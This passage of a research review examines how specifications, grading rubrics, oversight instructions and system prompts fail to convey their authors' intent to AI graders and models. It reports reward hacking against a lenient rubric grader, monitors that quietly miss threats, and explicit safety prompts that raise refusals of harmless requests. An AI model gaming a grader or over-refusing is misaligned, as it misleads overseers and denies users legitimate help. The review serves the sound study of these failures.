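| Clifford and colleagues, June 2026 | Principles inferred from preferences | Six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 mini | 73% agreement |

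The results are not comparable. Berlin and Swanda's rate is tiny partly because few ordinary conversations contain anything harmful. Newer models have replaced those in the table, and a search found no repeat of Zhang and colleagues' experiment on the newer ones. Better models should make fewer careless mistakes, but they can't learn from a spec what its authors left out.

The findings about Anthropic are also dated because He et al. used rules from 2023, when Anthropic's constitution was a list of short instructions. A panel of five judges will split on half of all cases if each judge independently departs from the usual reading 13% of the time. But two rules, including one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", split the panel more than 85% of the time, compared with 94% if the judges had tossed coins.

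Some of this disagreement may come from the researchers' editing. The original rules were for choosing between two answers, and He and colleagues turned them into requirements that begin "Your response must". A model can perhaps judge which of two answers about a spreadsheet formula better shows a desire for humanity's benefit, but it is much stranger to ask whether a single answer shows only that desire.

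*Living constitutions* (2026) describes how the document has changed since then. The 2023 version drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's Sparrow rules, so two of the documents Ahmed and colleagues tested overlapped. The current version favours broad values over rigid rules and explains the considerations behind them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the choice as between clear rules and cultivated judgment. If Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment, it may accept several different answers to a hard case, in which case disagreement between readers is not necessarily a fault in the text.

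The search also found no test that gave the current constitution to several models and compared their readings. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of an evaluation of Claude models, describes a test of behaviour, in which an investigator model builds scenarios from 40 areas of the constitution and scores the tested model from −3 to +3. In each area, the guidance is specific enough to differ from what any well-behaved model would do. Choosing such areas is sensible for testing whether Claude follows the constitution, but it probably leaves out many of the passages that readers are most likely to interpret differently.

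### OpenAI's record of intended verdicts

None of the tests so far recorded what a spec's own authors meant. OpenAI came closer in March 2026 with *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes 596 test conversations covering 225 important clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation comes with a short rubric explaining what compliance would mean in that case. In one, a developer has set up "HaikuBot" to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, a reply complies only if it gives one haiku.

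GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, given the spec, the conversation and the rubric. An answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with later models at 84% and 87%. The grader was also the top-scoring model, and GPT-5 had helped write the prompts and rubrics. Ahmed and colleagues found that some judges slightly favoured their own answers, so small differences between the scores may not mean much.

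Guo and Wolfe write that "theoretically, the spec is sufficient" for grading, but that in practice a rubric makes the grader more accurate. A grader with the complete spec evidently still misses some of what OpenAI's staff intend. The 72–89% scores are also poor evidence of how clear the spec is by itself, because the grader had a rubric and didn't have to work out the HaikuBot verdict from the spec's ranking of developers above users.

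To check the rubrics, staff wrote sample answers and people labelled each as compliant or not. When a verdict based on the rubric differed from the label, a reviewer decided whether the rubric was wrong, the grader had misread it or the person had mislabelled the answer. This is more careful than always blaming the model, but it leaves out the possibility that the clause itself supports both verdicts. A reviewer who finds such a clause can write one reading into the rubric and leave the spec unchanged.

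Guo and Wolfe say the rubrics could also show where models interpret the spec as intended "without help", but leave this for future work. OpenAI could grade the sample answers without the rubrics and count how often the verdicts match the human labels. That would measure actual understanding, at least by one model. To measure a clarity gap, OpenAI would also need the spec writers' own predictions, which Guo and Wolfe don't report, and more cases, since 596 conversations for 225 clauses average fewer than three per clause.

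## Grader rubrics and the knowledge their authors leave out

OpenAI gave its grader a short rubric for each test conversation because the grader was less accurate with the Model Spec alone. But the person who writes a rubric can also leave out things she takes for granted. Several research teams have compared graders' verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers, and the differences suggest some of what rubrics leave out.

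### From a criterion to a score

In training, a grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for asking about other symptoms. An answer that says "get emergency help now" and asks about other symptoms earns 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7, if the grader counts that phrase as telling the user to call an ambulance, but only 0.2 if the grader doesn't. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so with the lower reward the model would learn to avoid a good phrase.

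Misread criteria can also change a benchmark's ranking. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 tasks with 2,593 criteria in total. Google's agent scored 67.7% and OpenAI's 66.4%. If all criteria had equal weight, a grader could produce that gap by wrongly failing OpenAI's agent on one criterion in every third task.

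Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens when a model trains against a grader that misreads criteria. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, while three stronger models checked the grader's verdicts. Early in the medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly credited. By the end they rejected 65%. The trained model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, rose for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain.

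The grader's misreadings fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. A stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. Most of the errors are the grader's fault, though an author who puts two requirements into one criterion makes the first kind more likely.

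The rubrics themselves had a problem that the stronger grader didn't fix. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The gains came mostly on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and no criterion had a negative weight. The rubric writers may have thought it too obvious to state that the extra material should be true.

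### Reading kappa and macro F1

Most of these comparisons report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, or a measure called macro F1. Suppose a physician and a grader each judge 100 answers against one criterion:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 72 | 8 |
| Physician: not met | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 82 of the 100 answers and would agree on about 69 by chance, so kappa is (82 − 69) / (100 − 69), or 0.42.

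Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so it counts a rare verdict as much as a common one. The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of answers on which the physician and the grader both chose it, divided by the number of times the physician chose it plus the number of times the grader did. For "met" this is 144 / (80 + 82), or 0.89. For "not met" it is 20 / (20 + 18), or 0.53. The macro F1 is therefore 0.71. A grader that always chose "met" would agree with the physician 80% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.44.

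A macro F1 of 0.71 may sound respectable, but this grader missed half of the answers that the physician failed.

### Agreement with experts

Sharma and colleagues had their criteria checked more carefully than most. One person drafted the criteria for each task, a second suggested changes until both were satisfied, and a third did a final review. Nine experts and three models then graded the agents' 303 reports. The macro F1 between models and experts was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 when there was also a middle verdict of "partially satisfied".

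Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity. It probably does, but much of the drop in macro F1 comes from having three options instead of two. Someone guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three, a drop of 17 points.

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against those verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, note that physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

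Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) found much lower agreement in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to plan research projects and rewarded it for the share of rubric items its plan satisfied. A language model had extracted the items from published papers. Machine-learning experts then compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. The majority view of three leading models on which plan was better matched the experts' majority view 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

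The experts and the models agreed little on individual rubric items, with a kappa of about 0.14 to 0.16. The models nearly always agreed when the experts thought a plan failed an item, but only about a third of the time when the experts thought it satisfied one. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, whereas the models failed it if they found any of seven faults, such as a weak justification. The two groups seem to have understood "satisfied" differently. Even so, the experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, so a rubric can improve a model even when graders and experts often disagree about its items.

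The models matched the experts more often on whether a plan addressed the stated requirements (78 to 84%) than on whether it was clear enough to carry out (50 to 66%). This gap is weaker evidence for concrete criteria than it looks, because the experts mostly favoured the trained model on requirements, which makes chance agreement more likely, and GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was about 0.33 on both questions. The contrast is clearer in the models' agreement with one another, where kappa was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything a rubric item required and at most 0.35 on whether it gave a good rationale.

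*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar contrast with human raters. Five models and three people judged the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but on two subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66% as high. Precise-looking criteria can still produce disagreement. In *Autorubric* (2026), the disagreement rate was 14 to 15% for criteria about enumeration and depth, 27.9% for those that called for critical analysis, and 36.7% for those with a numerical threshold, though the last figure comes from only 30 verdicts.

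### Visible features and unstated conventions

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked more closely at where graders and people disagree. They collected 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks that already had human verdicts. They then gave the same criteria, without examples, to three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and to two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which choose from a fixed set of verdicts without writing out any reasoning.

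The ELLIPSE benchmark contains essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits. The level descriptions for cohesion mention features a reader can point to, such as "transitional words". Those for grammar differ mainly in the number of errors, with "many errors" at level 2, "some errors" at level 3 and "minimal errors" at level 4.

The table shows how often graders gave the exact level the human raters had settled on. The last column shows how often one rater matched the others.

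| Criterion | Jev and the three language models | Decider | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay cohesion | 36–45% | 53% | 45% |
| Essay grammar | 0–19% | 41% | 50% |
| Chatbot "discusses topics in depth" | 4% | 4% | 58% |
| Engaging reply, PersonaChat conversations | 17–27% | 12% | 61% |
| Engaging reply, Topical-Chat conversations | 56–63% | 54% | 59% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time on the essays and 33% on the conversations. Scores far below that mean the graders were applying the scale in a consistently different way. On grammar, Luna put 192 of the 258 essays at level 1, a level the raters had used once in 516 ratings. (The result for depth is less secure, since it rests on only 25 conversations.)

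Jev was nevertheless good at telling better essays from worse ones. The correlation between its ranking and the raters' average was 0.48, about the same as the correlation between the two raters. Its mistake was to place nearly every essay too low. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every verdict by one level, Jev and the three language models matched the raters on 47 to 60% of the essay judgments, compared with 51% for a human rater. All four seem to have lacked knowledge of what an ordinary learner's essay looks like, which the raters could have picked up in training.

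The two rows on engaging replies had identical wording, but raters gave the top level to 59% of the PersonaChat replies and only 35% of the Topical-Chat ones. Rao and Callison-Burch think the raters judged each reply against others in the same collection. A grader that sees only one conversation can't make that comparison.

In another case, the criterion was whether a reply made good use of a given fact, but three of the conversations didn't include one. Raters passed all 18 replies in those conversations, while Jev failed 16 of them. The criterion didn't cover this situation, which its author may never have considered.

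Asking several graders would not have exposed most of these problems. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models made much the same errors.

### A resemblance to the curse of knowledge

Someone who has scored hundreds of learners' essays knows roughly how many errors to expect in one, so "some errors" means something fairly definite to her. She can easily overlook this standard because she supplies it every time she reads the phrase. Similarly, once people had learned what "the goose hangs high" meant, the meaning seemed to come from the words.

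The resemblance is only partial, because nobody asked the rubric writers how well they expected readers to do. ELLIPSE's raters received training, which suggests that its creators did not expect the level descriptions to be enough. The knowledge was lost later, when other people gave the descriptions to graders who had not had the training. A team that borrows a well-tested rubric could easily make this mistake, because the rubric's good record is partly due to the people who applied it.

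Missing conventions are only one possible explanation for the graders' errors. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from those errors and ran no experiment that changed the text. They could not rule out that the graders read too literally, shared habits from their training or were reluctant to give top marks. Disagreement among the raters could also explain some of the errors. Nearly half of the essay scores fell halfway between two levels. Rounding them up made the graders look harsher, but Jev and the language models still gave scores that were too low when the researchers rounded down.

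The researchers may have introduced some of the omissions themselves. They wrote their own versions of the criteria and compared these with what the raters had read only for ELLIPSE. The other benchmarks' instructions may have stated the conventions that seemed to be missing. Even for ELLIPSE, the researchers' wording described level 5 as "native-like facility", which could have pushed the graders towards a stricter standard.

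The Decider's result is the hardest to fit into this account. Given the same text and no examples, it matched the ELLIPSE raters 47 to 51% of the time, depending on the answer format, which is almost as often as they matched each other. Its developer doesn't list ELLIPSE among its training data. Either the text was enough for some readers, or the Decider had learned a similar standard from something else.

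The human ratings don't always reflect a rubric's intended meaning either. One criterion reserved its top level for answers that were "entirely accurate". Two of three raters gave that level to an answer with the claim that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. DeepSeek's objection was that these sets are LCD televisions with LED backlighting, and all the graders in the main comparison marked the answer down. A rubric author who cared about accuracy would presumably agree with the lower scores.

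Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same texts to untrained human readers, who would be naive readers in the sense used here. If these readers also placed most of the essays too low, the likely cause would be a missing standard. If they matched the trained raters, the problem would more likely be the graders.

### Rubrics that do not determine a winner

Some gaps in a rubric remain however carefully the grader reads it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question about getting to campus. One offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in no more than 12 words. Each meets a different two of the rubric's four criteria. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its two criteria carry 70% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if the other two do. Without weights, the rubric doesn't determine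 which answer is better.

Graders often pick a winner when criteria conflict, even if the rubric doesn't say how to weigh them. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact result on each criterion and told them to report such conflicts as undetermined. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In a similar test, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1-sol judged full answers under a rubric that didn't say how to weigh the criteria, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

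If the grader happens to share the author's priorities, its verdicts will look right, and she may take that as proof that the rubric was clear.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives an example closer to safety work, a rubric OpenAI has proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. The rubric uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, so the grader has to settle on one meaning before scoring an answer.

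### When experts disagree with one another

A clarity gap can exist only if there is an intended verdict to communicate, and Borgohain and Mariathas's study of HealthBench suggests that some cases may not have one. The researchers analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each of whom decided whether a chatbot's answer met a criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. When two physicians disagree, any grader must contradict one of them, so even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of individual verdicts.

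The criterion physicians were applying explained 15.8% of the variation in their verdicts, but only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. A handful of badly written criteria therefore can't account for most of the disputes. Differences in how lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

The wording may still be partly at fault. A criterion may be clear for most answers but ambiguous for one, and Borgohain and Mariathas count that ambiguity as part of the case. Some of the remainder is probably inconsistency within each physician, but no physician judged the same case twice, so its size is unknown.

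Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. They disagreed in 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, with no settled answer to the question. Physicians can evidently agree on how to grade an answer to an open question if they have the facts. But this classification explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

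When physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, the criterion's author may be just as undecided, like someone who asks for "a reasonable number of questions" with no number in mind. Or she may have a firm verdict that half the physicians missed. Their votes would look the same in either case.

People who develop a rubric together can still interpret it differently. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) describes three readers who helped develop a rubric for Korean essays and then used it to score 30 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the readers reached 0.61 for the total score but only 0.09 to 0.19 for creativity and natural phrasing. The study is small, but its readers had taken part in discussions that a newcomer would have missed. If a newcomer had scored creativity differently from all three, it would be hard to identify a shared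 meaning that she had misunderstood.

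## Oversight instructions and system prompts

Someone who writes a rubric can usually look through the scores and ask why an answer failed. People who write oversight instructions have less chance to do this, because an overseer may apply the instructions to millions of conversations with nobody present who knows what the writer meant. System prompts are used under the same conditions. A developer puts this text before every conversation to establish how a model should behave, and the model can't ask the developer what it means.

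### Misreadings that nobody sees

Suppose a company has a model read a million conversations and escalate "credible threats" to its staff. A thousand of them contain a threat that the instruction's author would want staff to see. The model takes "credible" to mean that the user has named a time and a place, so it escalates only 700 of the thousand, along with 50 harmless conversations. Staff find that 93% of the escalated conversations deserve attention and conclude that the instruction works.

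The other 300 threats are among the 999,250 conversations that nobody reads. If staff checked 1,000 of those conversations at random, they would have a 74% chance of finding no threats.

If the model read the instruction too broadly, the author would notice within days, because harmless conversations would fill the queue. An author who revises the instruction based on what she sees will therefore tend to narrow it, even if the model already reads it too narrowly.

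### Rules that a program can check

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) found a similar asymmetry in rules for AI agents. A few lines of code can enforce a rule to keep logs for 24 months, but someone has to judge whether a disclosure is adequate. Many rules mix the two. In one example, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. If a system leaves that question to the program, the program may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and no judge will see the case. The reverse mistake, paying a model to compare two dates, wastes money but is easier to notice because the calls can be counted.

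To test whether models can sort rules this way, Rhodes gathered 832 conditions from six sources: two benchmarks with obvious answers, the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a working credit agent, and a synthetic set. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each judged whether a fixed procedure could settle each condition without interpretation or the condition needed judgment.

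The models agreed almost perfectly on the benchmarks, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but the kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA.

The lowest figure came from GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o labelled 41 conditions checkable and Llama labelled 145, with 39 on both lists. The two models gave the same label to 123 of the 231 conditions (53%), compared with the 42% expected by chance. They seem to have agreed on which conditions were most mechanical but applied different thresholds, much like the graders who could rank essays but scored nearly all of them too low. The instruction allowed "no interpretation", and a strict reader could say that almost every legal phrase needs some.

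The table shows how often each model's label differed from a reference label.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgment called checkable | Regulatory text: checkable called judgment | Credit agent's rules: judgment called checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. A developer who had tested it only on regulations would have wrongly expected it to be cautious on the agent's rules too. The last column covers only 24 conditions, and 20 came from rules that the agent's developers graded partly by program, so its exact figures are uncertain.

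The agent's rules also look easier to check automatically than they are. One of them forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer gave it explicitly. The agent fills in the consent field itself, so a program that reads the field can confirm only that the agent claims to have consent. When all four models called one of the agent's conditions checkable, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% for regulatory text.

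Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since the three models that had not changed gave the same labels 97 to 99% of the time when Rhodes repeated the identical test months later. Neutral changes in wording had much more effect. They led GPT-4o to give contradictory labels for 44% of disputed conditions and Opus for 33%, compared with 7% and 5% of clear ones. Rhodes takes this instability and the models' decisive answers as evidence that the models are unreliable and that the conditions are not simply ambiguous. The decisive answers are weak evidence, because the instruction forbade hedging. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, so current models may label the conditions better.

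### A longer instruction with worked examples

The models may have disagreed because the instruction was too brief. Rhodes tested this explanation by rewriting the instruction while keeping the models and conditions the same. One version restated the definition as a procedure. A much longer version added a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. Rhodes decided in advance that a fall of more than five percentage points in the share of disputed conditions would support the explanation.

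The restatement made little difference on regulatory text, but the longer version cut the share of disputed conditions from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. The share stayed at 33% for the credit agent's rules, though 12 conditions became disputed and 12 others no longer were.

With the longer instruction, the models all agreed on how to label 71 regulatory conditions that they had previously disputed. The next question was whether those labels were correct.

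| Labels for regulatory conditions | Match with reference labels |
|---|---|
| Unanimous under the original instruction | 88.8% |
| The 71 disputed conditions, majority vote under the original instruction | 49.3% |
| The same 71, unanimous under the longer instruction | 57.7% |
| The same 71, if every answer were "checkable" | 74.6% |
| Newly unanimous with eight different examples | 75.9% |

Comparing 57.7% with 88.8% makes the longer instruction look worse than it was, because the models had already agreed on the easier conditions. On the same 71 conditions, the longer instruction raised accuracy by about eight points. But calling every condition checkable would have been more accurate still. An author who looked only at agreement would have thought she had fixed the problem.

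In 29 of the 30 errors, a model sent a checkable condition to a judge. The extra text seems to have made the models more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of condition apart. For an overseer, this is the safer mistake, but it creates a lot of unnecessary work for the judge.

Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct and changed nothing else. This version settled about 58 disputed conditions, about 50 of them among the original 71. Much of its higher accuracy could come from not settling conditions that the first examples had settled wrongly. The reported significance test (p = 0.031) also treats the two groups as separate samples, although they largely overlap. Still, the choice of examples clearly affected which conditions the models agreed on, and an author checking either set would have found nothing wrong.

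The accuracy figures are less secure, because a model supplied the reference labels for regulatory text. That model labeled 153 of the 231 conditions (66%) checkable, while a person who sorted 53 whole FINRA rules labeled only 20 (38%) checkable. Rhodes attributes the difference to whole rules being harder to check than single conditions, which is plausible. But if the reference model labeled too many conditions checkable, as Llama did, some of the 29 answers counted as errors were correct. The human-labeled rules still support the finding that models disagree, since the kappas between models on those 53 rules were 0.34 to 0.48.

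Rhodes also recorded predictions before testing the second set of examples, which comes close to the missing experiment on authors' expectations. Rhodes predicted that 25 to 41% of conditions would stay disputed and that the new consensus would be less than 70% accurate. The results were 40.7% and 75.9%. Rhodes was too pessimistic about accuracy, but had just seen the first set of examples do badly. A prediction made before any test would have been better evidence of how clear the instruction seemed to its author.

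### More explicit safety prompts

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports a similar result from varying how explicit system prompts were. The study used prompts with eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each priority had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions with a fallback for uncertain cases. A vague refusal prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one described the requests to refuse, and the fallback version added what to do when the user's intent was unclear.

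Thirteen models then answered safe and unsafe requests. A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. The last two columns below show the average results as refusal rates for one imaginary model.

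| System prompt | c | d′ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 | 80% | 5.8% |

More explicit prompts made models more likely to refuse, but the change in how well they told dangerous requests from harmless ones (d′) was too small to distinguish from chance. An author who checked the prompt only on dangerous requests would see a steady improvement and miss the additional refusals of harmless requests.

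However, the versions differed in content as well as clarity. The vague answering prompts only told the model to be helpful, while the fallback versions also told it to refuse clearly harmful requests. Several other fallback prompts also mentioned refusing. Some of the extra refusals may therefore show that the models interpreted the added sentences correctly.

The scoring was also rough. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not count an answer as a refusal if the model declined an unsafe request but offered a safe alternative. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with 69% of the final labels. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests, though the main pattern was the same when all 13 models were given the same 28.

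Models followed the prompts' priorities only loosely. They asked for clarification in 47% of responses when the prompt favoured it and in 32% otherwise. Prompts that favoured refusing raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%.

### What developers leave out

An author can clarify only the requirements she remembers to include. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the requirements that prompts leave out. They wrote 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the answers also met the other 10.

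Models guessed an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases, where a guess counted only if at least 98% of their answers met the requirement. They did best on format, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and worst on requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%). For example, a travel adviser should mention visas only when the trip crosses a border. This result is discouraging for oversight instructions, which consist largely of conditional requirements, although none of the three tasks was about safety.

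The guesses were also unstable. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as success on stated ones. After model updates, success fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. Answers from the August version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May 2024 version. An author whose prompt seems to work may therefore be relying on behavior specific to one model version.

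Developers may also state obvious requirements and omit less obvious ones. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues took some requirements from real developers' prompts and found that models met 65.2% of them without being told. But the researchers found other requirements by looking for mistakes in models' answers, so those were bound to be harder to guess.

Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, distinguish between not knowing what you want from a model and not knowing how to ask for it. Only the second can produce a clarity gap. Yang and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they wrote the prompts themselves instead of studying developers at work. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators thought it was important.

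Stating every requirement in the prompt can cause models to miss some of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Few of the requirements that models met less often obviously conflicted, so the models were probably losing track of them. Newer models should handle longer lists, but developers also give them longer prompts.

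In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined a 1,490-line system prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One part told the agent to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, while the parts on committing code and proposing changes said "NEVER" to use it. Mason thinks different teams wrote these passages, or one team wrote them at different times. Each passage could have seemed clear to whoever wrote it. An ordinary program might stop with an error when its instructions conflict, but a language model follows one and continues. It may choose sensibly, by treating the narrower instruction as an exception. Mason analysed the text but did not test which instruction the agent followed.

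### Users who spell out less

Some people seem to be leaving more for models to infer. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. For example, a user might now write "to English" instead of "translate this to English".

Part of the fall came from longer conversations, in which a user can write "continue" and rely on what came before. Among first prompts alone, the share still fell from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić conclude that people have come to expect models to infer more. But the 2025 users may have been different people, and all the prompts came from conversations that users chose to share.

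These were mostly ordinary users, and the trend may not extend to people who write system prompts. Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trend in a small sample connected with a forum for discussing prompting techniques. They also did not measure whether the shorter prompts worked. As models improve, users who leave out the verb could be accurately judging what the models will understand.

Leaving out facts is riskier. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared complete factual questions with versions that lacked necessary details. Five models answered 59.9% of the complete questions correctly and 31.8% of the incomplete ones. They got 34.5% of the incomplete questions wrong, and asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third. A user in a conversation can catch some of these errors and add the missing detail, but the person who wrote an oversight instruction will not be there to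 do so.

### Instructions to human raters

People who label data for AI companies also work from written instructions, often without meeting whoever wrote them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which raters ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some raters favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Someone who wants the model to direct people to help can easily forget to specify that it must be available where they live. Correcting this often means paying for new labels.

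Raters can also misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that raters asked to label only a model's reply may label the whole exchange instead. They could then label a polite refusal unsafe because the user's request was vile. Other disagreements come from vague policies or from differences in values. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. A majority vote hides which of these problems caused a disagreement.

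*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 papers on labelling and draws on interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. It cites a study in which managers blamed raters for widespread disagreement and refused to pay many of them, although disagreement on that scale usually suggests unclear instructions or missing information. Managers who blame the raters have no reason to reread the instructions they wrote.

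Using professional raters doesn't guarantee that labels will be read the same way. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a professional labelling team and a non-expert classified the same 90 cases and chose the same label less than half the time, with a kappa of 0.17. The two strongest models reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other on those cases, so a team that had tested its labels only on models would have had little warning that people would disagree. The researchers plan to use fewer labels and define them by conditions that a rater can check.

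Other written instructions have worked well. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) describes a scoring guide for advice from chatbots. Two lay raters received worked examples and descriptions of the score levels, took a comprehension test, and then scored 191 answers. The kappas between their average scores and the authors' own were 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 on the guide's three scales. Because the comparison is with the authors' scores, these figures show how well the raters recovered the intended meaning. They somewhat overstate the agreement, since this form of kappa gives partial credit for near misses and averaging two raters cancels some of their errors. The study also doesn't show whether the text, the examples or the comprehension test produced the agreement.

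Mu and colleagues made a similar comparison with models. They divided OpenAI's safety instructions into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology, and labelled 518 replies themselves. The largest model they tested matched their labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. The researchers had revised the wording by hand until it worked well on those same replies, so agreement would probably be lower on new ones.

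## Experiments on warnings, incentives and perspective-taking

Writers who learn that they overestimate their own clarity may try to correct the error on their own before testing a specification on raters or models. They might keep the bias in mind, give themselves a reason to be accurate, or imagine being the reader. Psychologists have tested all three remedies, mostly with poor results. Some made people's judgments less self-centred but no more accurate.

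### Warnings and rewards

Pohl and Hell (1996) warned people about the error, but according to Tullis and Feder, the warning did not reduce it. The speakers in Keysar and Henly's study also overestimated their success despite a warning. An author can't learn from a warning how large her own error is or which sentence contains it. She can accept that writers are generally overconfident and still see nothing wrong with the rule she has written.

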